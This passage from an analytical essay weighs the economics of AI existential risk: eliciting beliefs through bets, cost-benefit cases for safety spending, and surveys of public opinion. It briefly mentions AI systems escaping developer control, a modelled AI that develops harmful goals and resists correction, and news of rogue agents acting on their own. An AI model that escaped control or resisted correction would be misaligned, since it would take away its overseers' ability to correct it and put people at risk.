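She has a reason to answer both questions honestly, because the most accurate answer earns her the most whether or not her husband recovers. The observer rewards her only for the accuracy of her answer about the outcome that occurs. A dollar may mean much more to her if her husband recovers, but if he does, it means the same whether or not he has the gene.

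The method needs a proxy whose odds the observer knows and the bettor accepts, such as a published statistic or a random draw. The proxy must also be related to the event. If the wife thought the gene equally common among men who recover and men who don't, her answers would fit any value of p. Finally, the observer must be able to recover her original belief from the result. This is simple with the gene, because asking about it doesn't change whether it is present.

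In another of Tsakas's examples, the husband enters a trial with a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. His wife thinks there is an 80% chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. By the same arithmetic, she gives him a 25% chance of recovery overall. That figure includes the effect of the drug, and the observer wants to know how likely she thought recovery was without it. She thinks the chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 25% × 20% = 5%. He had a 50% chance of getting the placebo, so she originally gave him a 5% / 50% = 10% chance of recovery. Together with her indifference about the insurance policy, this implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

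Tsakas compares the approach to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces a doubtful assumption about one variable with a more believable assumption about another. Here, the doubtful assumption is that the wife doesn't care whether her husband recovers, and the more believable one is that she doesn't care about the gene once she knows whether he has recovered.

If no suitable proxy exists, an observer can nearly always create one. He might show a person a forecast that humanity will die out before 2050 and tell her the odds that it came from an expert rather than a random device. He then asks how likely it is that the forecast came from the expert if humanity survives, and how likely if it doesn't. In 2050 he can pay her for the first answer but not the second, which earns a reward only if everyone is dead. She may still answer the second question honestly, but she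 has no financial reason to, so her answer is no different from a survey response.

He can still learn something from the answer he can pay for about what she believes after she has seen the forecast. Suppose the expert wrote 23% of such forecasts, and she puts the chance that the expert wrote this one at 20% if humanity survives. Her missing answer, the chance if humanity goes extinct, can't be above 100%, so her probability of extinction must be at least (23 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 4%. There is no useful upper limit. Her probability of extinction is 10% if the missing answer is 50%, and 50% if the missing answer is 26%. Seeing the forecast raised her probability of extinction, so her original probability would be lower.

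Small errors in her answers can also change the estimate substantially. If her answer about extinction is 50% and she says 21% for survival when she means 20%, the estimate falls from 10% to about 7%. If someone put extinction at one in a thousand, their answer about survival would have to be only 0.03 percentage points below the proxy's overall odds, and few people can report their beliefs that precisely.

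### Earlier warning events

An observer might instead look for a warning that would come while money was still useful, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control for a month without killing anyone. Such an event is a poor proxy in Tsakas's sense, because nobody can publish reliable odds for it. People would also have strong feelings about it even if they knew humanity would survive. But they could bet on it directly and spend their winnings.

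A bet of this kind shows roughly how likely a person thinks the warning is, but an observer would still have to infer how likely that person thinks extinction is. Suppose two people both put the probability of the warning at 20%. One thinks extinction would happen in 40% of cases with a warning and 2.5% of cases without one, so she puts extinction at 10%. The other thinks it would happen in 5% of cases with a warning and never otherwise, so he puts it at 1%. They would place the same bets on the warning, although she considers extinction ten times as likely as he does.

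*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. But growth that fast might make them much richer even without the bet. If a dollar would then be worth only half as much to them, they would need a chance of one in three to break even. This is an effect of state-dependent utility, which affects a bet on extinction far more.

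Someone who expects explosive growth may also expect it to go well rather than end in catastrophe. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has changed the world economy dramatically by the end of 2044, for better or worse. He hasn't decided which he expects, whereas Caplan thinks AI will take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. The bet is about how powerful AI will become, and two people could agree about that while disagreeing completely about the danger.

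### The case for asking people directly

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli concludes that any complete solution to the identification problem needs evidence beyond people's choices. One approach, from Karni and David Schmeidler, is to ask people to compare imaginary situations with fixed probabilities. The husband might compare a 50% chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" with a 30% chance of "$80 and the operation has failed". His own estimate of the operation's chance of success doesn't affect his answers, so they show only how he values money in each case. Combined with his real bets, they reveal how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed.

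Nobody could offer him that choice in reality, since nobody can sell him a successful operation, so many economists distrust such questions. The questions also can't fully recover the beliefs of the devastated husband, who would still be indifferent to money if his wife died. But his answers would show that he pays nothing for a bet on her death because he wouldn't care about the winnings, not because he thinks she can't die.

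An observer can study spending on a catastrophe the same way. Suppose a voter says she would pay $500 a year for a programme that she knew would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but she will pay only $5 a year for a real programme. If her answer is sincere and she values each reduction in risk in proportion to its size, she must think the real programme would cut the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point. She may think extinction is very unlikely or that the programme would hardly help. The observer can find out which by also asking her how likely extinction would be without the programme.

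Edi Karni and Jacques Drèze argued that an observer could learn a person's beliefs from her choices if she could influence the event, as a government can when it pays for safety research. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) argues that this isn't enough in general, for instance when the observer sees a person's bets but not what she does to affect the outcome. Similarly, an observer can see what a government spends on safety, but not how much it thinks the spending will achieve.

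In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the second of his 2019 papers, Baccelli softens his earlier conclusion. He argues that the choices of people who don't maximise expected utility can sometimes reveal their beliefs. Mononen gives the example of someone so cautious that she judges every insurance policy by its worst outcome. She buys cover until she would be equally well off injured or healthy, which shows an observer how she values money in each condition. But the method works only for events in which the person cares what she receives, so it doesn't help with extinction.

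Asking people what they believe can be far more informative than looking at their bets. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, both sides gave their probabilities. Colbourn thought that AGI was at most five years away and had roughly a 90% chance of leading to doom. The other bettor put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year over the next decade. Nobody could have worked out this gap from the bet, which the other bettor proposed partly to raise more money for animal welfare.

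Asking people directly for their probabilities has its own weaknesses. People face no penalty for a careless answer, and they may exaggerate the danger to attract funding or play it down to protect their company. They may also have had no estimate until someone asked. Bets don't solve these problems for extinction, because no one who bet on it could collect if it happened.

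## What ordinary values would justify spending

An observer who can't infer a society's beliefs from its choices can still calculate the break-even probability, which is how likely an AGI catastrophe would have to be for a given budget to be just worthwhile. The calculation assumes that the society values lives as its government already does when it regulates cars and factories. If even firm sceptics think the catastrophe is more likely than the break-even probability, their doubts don't justify refusing to spend. A lack of concern for future generations doesn't justify it either, as long as the calculation counts only people alive today.

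The test shows what a society should do by its own everyday standards, but not why it does otherwise. Governments often fail the same test for other dangers, as a later section explains.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It summarises how people trade money against small risks and isn't a limit on what anyone would pay to rescue a particular person.

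Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to measure the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can look at what people spend on things like bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European ones tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

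The wage method has the same identification problem. A roofer who accepts an extra $500 a year for an added 1-in-10,000 risk of death seems to value his life at $5 million. But if he believes the added risk is only 1 in 20,000, the same choice implies $10 million. Anyone who uses his wage to value his life has to assume that he knows the real odds. That assumption is fair for roofing, where people have seen accidents, which is one reason to take values from familiar risks and apply them to AGI.

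### A case for spending without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument from the vast number of future people is a poor guide for a democratic government. Many voters reject its premise, and a government that fully accepted it would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley therefore apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

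They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

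Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes vaccine development, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. The benefit to the United States would be

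0.055% × 330 million people × $7 million = $1.27 trillion.

They assume that the whole benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive. These assumptions are cautious. With the Department of Transportation's main figure, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

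The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This figure is defended by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Anyone who puts the total risk for the decade below 0.1% has to disagree, because no package can remove more risk than there is. Such a person could share all the values behind the argument and still oppose the programme.

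They also allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, out of about $320 billion in itemised costs. By their cautious arithmetic, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's figures put the risk from AI at roughly 1% per decade, so the spending would need to remove only about a 700th of that risk.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because each precaution reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research that halves the first chance lowers the total by 0.5 percentage points. A monitoring network that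 halves the second chance then lowers it by only another 0.25. If Shulman and Thornley are right that the best precautions pass a cost-benefit test, a society's indifference to the far future explains little of its failure to take them.

In an online discussion of the chapter, Ord objected to the claim that longtermism demands too much, arguing that a person can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of the living. Most people who think foreigners matter equally also accept such limits. Others think it would be especially terrible to be the generation that ended a chain of 10,000 generations, however many people might have followed. Ord's book recommends spending at least 100 times as much as the world does now, and perhaps 1% of world output in the long run. He thought this was close to the chapter's $400 billion,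 which is about 2% of one year's American GDP.

The reply was that the chapter criticises only the best-known longtermist argument, which appeals to the enormous number of future people. Other longtermist arguments may not be too demanding, but they don't establish how much a billion dollars must reduce the risk to be worth spending. The $400 billion covers ten years, or about 0.2% of GDP a year. A longtermist and a selfish taxpayer who accepted Ord's probabilities and the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk would both fund the package, but they would disagree about where a government should stop spending.

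### Jones's calculation for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same value of life to AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

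Jones puts little weight on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. Covid also differs from AI because people could protect themselves by staying at home, which wouldn't protect them from AGI. The response to Covid therefore shows how much people dislike a risk of death, but not whether they will pay for a precaution that benefits everyone else as much as them.

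His main argument uses the value of a statistical life. If avoiding one expected death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of income a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and real spending might remove only a little of it.

To allow for this, Jones derives a rule for the best share of income to spend, s:

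s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With consumption of $56,000 a year, v is about 180. For a rough lower estimate, Jones sets η to 0.01 and δ to 1%, so the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

If the risk is 1%, spending 1% more lowers it by one ten-thousandth of its value, or one in a million. That reduction is worth $10 to each person. The budget should therefore grow until a further 1% increase would cost $10 per person. At that point, it would be $1,000 per person, or 1.8% of a year's consumption.

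The full model assumes that the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, that at most half of it can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Spending that much would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
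| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is twenty years away | 10.2 |
| As many future people count as are alive now | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or the money would have done too little. For example, optimal spending is zero if the risk is 0.1% and everything else is as in the main case. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In an August 2025 talk, Jones called a third of that amount easy to justify.

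The large percentages are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equations seem to include the risk reduction from all ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If they included the cost of all ten, the optimal spending in the main case would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were at least about 2.4%.

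The rough estimate holds up better after this correction. Its $1,000 per person becomes the total for ten years, or $100 a year. For the whole United States, that is about $33 billion a year, still about 18 times what the philanthropic funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

The two versions give different results because they rest on different guesses about what the first dollars achieve. Raising a ten-year budget from $100 to $1,000 per person lowers the risk by about 2% of its level in the rough version and about 0.4% in the full model. Nobody has measured either figure, so two economists who agreed about the danger and the value of life could still disagree about whether to spend tens of billions of dollars a year or nothing.

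### How much to pay for complete safety

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much a benevolent planner would pay to remove the danger completely. They don't estimate what the money would actually achieve, so their figures are upper limits on a sensible budget. If AI made the economy grow by 30% a year, the planner discounted the future at 3% a year, and every doubling of consumption added the same amount to welfare, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The figure is so high because consumption growing by 30% a year would return to its original level about seven years after an eightfold cut, while extinction would destroy everything that came afterwards.

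The paper concludes that society should spend at least 10% of consumption even if the risk is as low as estimated by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who puts it below 0.01%, but its numbers don't support that conclusion. The calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, then gives it a 1% chance of having harmful goals from the start and another 1% chance of developing them later and resisting correction, for a total risk of about 2%. To reproduce LeCun's 0.01% elsewhere, the paper assumes that a takeover has only a 1-in-200 chance of happening. If the calculation included that chance, the planner would pay roughly 0.1% of consumption a year. This would still be close to $20 billion a year in the United States, but the planner would pay that much only for complete safety, which nobody can provide.

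### The break-even probability

A smaller example shows more clearly what someone must believe in order to refuse. Suppose a programme costs $10 per person, once, and would halve the risk of an AGI catastrophe that would kill everyone. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the programme, then at $10 million per life it breaks even when

p × ½ × $10,000,000 = $10,

so p is two in a million. For the United States the programme would cost about $3.3 billion.

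Most published estimates are far higher. If LeCun thought the risk was exactly 0.01%, or 100 in a million, the programme would be worth $500 to him. He has said only that the risk is lower than this, so his figure could be below the break-even point. Growiec and Prettner also report an estimate of 0.38% from superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting short-run events in forecasting tournaments. At that risk, the programme would be worth $19,000 per person. The man who bet against Greg Colbourn is one of the few who could consistently decline the programme, because his estimate of about one in a million over the decade would make it worth only $5 to him.

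The amount worth spending also depends on the period considered. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* converts forecasts from a 2022 tournament into expected deaths worldwide from AI-caused extinction: about 10,000 by 2030, 2.9 million by 2050 and 39.3 million by 2100. The 2030 figure implies a risk of about one in a million. A person with these forecasts would pay $10 for a programme that worked until 2050 but not for one that worked only until 2030.

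A programme that halves the risk for $10 per person would be exceptionally good value. But if people expect it to be only half as effective, the risk must be twice as probable to justify the same spending.

| Share of the risk that $10 per person removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10% |

If the programme removes 1% of the risk, someone who accepts LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% is indifferent about paying. If it removes 0.01%, the superforecasters should refuse to pay, but an AI researcher who gives the median estimate of 5% should still pay. If it removes 0.001%, the researcher should refuse too. The estimate in Jones's full model is pessimistic by comparison, with the first $10 per person removing only about 0.004% of the risk.

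A lower value of life has less effect. Gans reports in *I think we will be ok* that the economist Judy Chevalier, commenting on Jones's paper, calculated that society's spending on asteroid protection implies a value of about $750,000 per life. At that value, the programme that halves the risk breaks even at a risk of 27 in a million, which is still below 0.01%. Chevalier's figure may understate how much people value life, because officials might spend little on asteroids if they underestimated the danger or doubted that they could deflect one.

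The programme's break-even probability is higher for a charitable donor than for a government. If she can save a life in a poor country for $5,000, the programme must save lives at least as cheaply, which raises the break-even probability to 0.4%. Even if she and her government both accepted the superforecasters' 0.38%, she might reasonably decline to fund a programme that the government should support.

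Passing the test also doesn't mean that a budget should grow. Suppose the risk is 100 in a million, an existing programme that costs $10 per person would halve it, and another $10 would lower it by only one in ten million more. The first reduction is worth $500 per person, but the second is worth only $1. Someone who believed this would support the programme but oppose expanding it.

### Whether the price of a life applies to large risks

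Economists measure the value of a statistical life using risks of around 1 in 10,000, and nobody knows how well this value applies to risks a thousand times larger. Taken literally, it implies that a person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of death, which is more than most people could raise. At some point, the amount people would pay for each extra percentage point of safety must fall. Jones allows for this by making each dollar more valuable to people as they give up more of their consumption.

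Large programmes also compete for the same income. If ten catastrophes each seemed to justify spending 15% of GDP, a society couldn't pay for all ten, even if each calculation looked sound on its own.

The standard figures may also be too low for a large risk. During the pandemic, the economist Jonathan Colmer argued that standard estimates probably understated the benefits of measures against Covid, though he thought the size of the error was very uncertain. People might pay more for each percentage point of risk removed when the danger is great, partly because money is less useful to someone who may soon die. The standard figures also come from accidents that kill one person at a time and leave her family, city and country intact. A parent might pay more to avoid a disaster that would kill her children as well.

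These doubts are a good reason to distrust Jones's percentages of GDP, such as a recommendation to spend 15.8% on AI safety, but they hardly affect the case for the small programme. Removing a two-in-a-million danger would be worth $20 to each person, and people make choices about risks of that size whenever they decide whether to take a long drive.

### When safety means slower AI

The calculations so far count spending as the only cost of safety. Gans thinks that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this isn't happening because AI is too valuable. If he is right, a cost-benefit analysis must also include the wealth and medical progress that people would lose by waiting.

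Jones examined this trade-off in a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how much risk people should accept. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, they should accept a 33% risk. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that a rich person gains little from becoming much richer, they should accept 2% or less. Growiec and Prettner find an even sharper drop. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts a risk of about 45% if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, but only 0.28% if extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, at a rate they consider realistic.

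Two governments could therefore agree that AGI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still disagree about whether to build it, only because one values great wealth more.

The answer in Jones's model changes again if AI would also halve death rates. Even people with little use for extra wealth would then accept a 25% risk of extinction, because a selfish person cares only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI. The result doesn't apply to anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Stanford GSB (2024) reports that Jones doesn't regard any of these results as predictions or recommendations.

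Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, uses similar considerations to argue for developing AI faster. He thinks people who care mainly about themselves, their families and others alive today have strong reasons to want advanced AI soon, because it could bring cures and wealth in time to help them. If so, the case for delay depends heavily on the interests of people who don't yet exist.

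About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe AGI would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would let about 0.75% of people alive today die. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points. A longtermist would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction.

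If AGI cures diseases without reversing ageing, the comparison favours Barnett too much. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure might give them only a few more years, whereas extinction would also take sixty or seventy years from every child. But if AGI did reverse ageing, someone who died the year before it arrived would lose far more than today's life expectancy suggests.

Barnett's argument doesn't count against safety research that doesn't slow AI down. The better the lives he hopes AI will bring, the more it is worth paying to protect them from extinction.

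## What people say about likelihood, badness and priority

Surveys can measure the public's beliefs and values separately. The most useful ones ask the same people how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much priority society should give to preventing it. Researchers can then check which of the first two answers predicts the third. If people who give prevention a low priority think the catastrophe less likely than others do, but just as bad, this suggests that their beliefs about likelihood explain the low priority. If they think it just as likely but less bad, this suggests that their values explain it. If neither answer predicts the priority, people may doubt that anyone can prevent the catastrophe, or they may never have connected the three questions.

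A correlation between the answers doesn't show which one influenced the other. Someone who already wants the government to regulate AI may state a high probability to support her case. Experiments that change one answer and measure the others are better evidence, but few people have run them.

### What people say about extinction

For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 Chinese people in 2023 and 251 more Americans in 2024. They also ran two experiments in 2023. They asked about extinction from any cause, with AI as one example, so their results are about attitudes to extinction in general.

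About two-thirds of each sample said that extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. The third who didn't call extinction bad may have little reason to pay to prevent it, though some of them presumably still don't want to die.

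The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. About three-quarters of each sample said at least 1%, so most participants did not dismiss the danger.

Most people also thought society could reduce the risk. In the first American survey, 92% said humanity could reduce it at least slightly. The 2024 sample rated governments the most able to help and ordinary citizens the least able. But someone can agree that the risk is reducible and still expect any real programme to achieve almost nothing. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were too coarse to detect this.

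The priority people gave to extinction depended on how the researchers asked. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing it and thought the world already spent 2%. But when the 2024 sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Its ranks varied more than they would have if everyone had ranked the issues at random, which means that many people must have put it near the top or the bottom of the list.

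Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, and 71% of American and 64% of Chinese participants gave a figure above their own estimate of the risk.

Taken at face value, this means that the median American would put extinction first if she thought it six times as likely. But the 30% threshold partly reflects her values. The paper cites a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, whose median estimate for the century was 6%, close to the American public's 5%. Yet many specialists would give extinction top priority at odds well below 30%, so the two groups seem to disagree mostly about the threshold. A person's threshold depends on how bad she thinks extinction would be, how much she thinks anyone can do about it, and how strongly she feels about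 problems such as poverty and illness.

### Two attempts to change people's priorities

In the first experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely a risk to everyone on Earth must be before it deserves top priority. One group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This comparison, meant to make the size of the larger loss obvious, lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%.

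Everyone then rated their preference between reducing extinction risks and dealing with five current problems, from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The group that had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers took this as evidence that people don't set their priorities mainly by comparing the likelihood of extinction with a threshold.

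That evidence is weaker than it looks. The share of people whose threshold was above their own estimate fell from 75% to 63%, so the city question took only about 12% of participants past their threshold. If each of them had then moved a full point towards preventing extinction, the average would have risen by only 0.12, which is close to the observed rise of 0.10.

In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants took a short course in calculating expected value. One exercise was about a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. The researchers hoped that trained participants would give extinction a higher priority, but the average priority was almost the same with training (−0.69) as without (−0.68).

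The training did lower people's estimates of the risk, with a median of 5% in the trained group and 12% in the untrained one. If people's priorities followed their probabilities, the trained group should have cared less about prevention, and it didn't. But the training may only have made people more careful about stating numbers, without changing how worried they were.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed. If so, a campaign that convinced the public that extinction was more likely, or that more was at stake, might not persuade people to give up anything else to prevent it. This may be because people care more about relieving present suffering than about protecting humanity's future. That would be a value gap, but the researchers didn't examine this explanation closely.

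### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

To find out what people think is bad about extinction, the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed comparing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Most people would rank these from best to worst in that order. Parfit expected most of them to see a bigger difference between the first two, because the second outcome already involves most of the deaths. He saw a bigger difference between the last two, because only extinction destroys the whole future.

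Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people find extinction uniquely bad, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. They counted a participant as holding this view if she thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question.

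| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
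| People die, but humanity reaches a utopia unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages leave out participants who didn't rank the three outcomes in the expected order, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic version.

More people saw something special about extinction when the victims were zebras, probably because they thought less about individual deaths. Asking about sterility instead of death had a similar effect in Britain, but the smaller difference in America could be due to chance. Adding a few sentences about humanity's long-term future more than doubled the share of people who saw extinction as special in both countries, which suggests that many hadn't considered that future. Schubert and colleagues therefore doubt that answers to the basic version reflect people's considered views.

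Some apparent differences in values are disagreements about facts. Two people with the same values will disagree about how bad extinction would be if one expects a utopia and the other expects centuries of war. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse.

People may also want humanity to last for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred a longer but smaller human future, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one.

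Schubert and colleagues think their results could partly explain why the world spends so little on preventing extinction. But a person who doesn't find extinction uniquely bad can still think it almost twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, or about 6.4 billion people. A 5% chance of a loss that size would justify a large budget even without concern for future generations.

The people devoted to reducing existential risk differed sharply from the public, as the table shows. They may have chosen the work because they found extinction uniquely bad, or they may equally have adopted that view from colleagues afterwards. Only 28 of them answered the basic version.

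### Never having thought about AI

Surveys can look for people who have never thought of AI as a danger to humanity by asking about extinction without mentioning AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tracks awareness of AI risk, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The organisation suspects that news of AI systems acting outside their developers' control caused the latest rise. It calls the method rough and trusts the trend more than the 34% figure. With a sample of 300, chance alone could shift a single figure by about five points either way.

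The other 66% include people who have never considered the risk, but also people who have considered it and ranked AI fourth. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults a similar open question. They estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. A year earlier, the polling company YouGov had asked people to choose up to three causes from a list, and 17% chose AI.

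Seeing AI on a list seems to have nearly doubled its share. The rise is more striking given that climate change, pandemics and asteroids all did worse on the list than in the open question, perhaps because people picked fewer causes from it. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may have no estimate of the danger from AI because they don't think of it on their own, but find it plausible once someone mentions it. Others may have already had an estimate but kept quiet for fear of looking silly, until they saw AI on the list and realized it was an acceptable answer.

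People often give high probabilities when asked for one. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, where Elsey and Moss work, found a median estimate of about a 15% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, although the most common answer was around 1%. Many people who would never have listed AI probably give it a substantial chance of causing extinction when asked. This suggests that they neglected the risk because it hadn't occurred to them, although some may have invented a number on the spot.

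*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides a small test of whether people who are unfamiliar with the arguments think the risk is smaller. Before a Harvard book talk in March 2026, audience members gave similar estimates whether or not they said they already knew the arguments. But they had all chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the result may not hold for the wider public.

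### American opinion in September 2026

By September 2026, after weeks of news about rogue AI agents and warnings from inside AI companies, most Americans expressed some worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), a Politico poll of 2,064 adults found that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These words don't correspond to definite probabilities, since one person may use "moderate" for a 1% risk and another for a 30% risk.

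The polls also show strong support for precautions. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Some of the support for safety rules therefore comes from people who worry more about misuse than about losing control of AI.

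In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but fewer people supported a pause: 48% favoured one and 31% wanted development to continue. At least 15% of those polled therefore saw such a risk and still didn't choose a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) helps to explain why. Most Americans in its survey worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China and that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs, so they wanted to slow it down without stopping it. People who take the danger seriously can share both of these reasons for not stopping.

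Politics also affects the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of progress in AI, so the evidence of danger can't by itself explain why only liberals became more worried.

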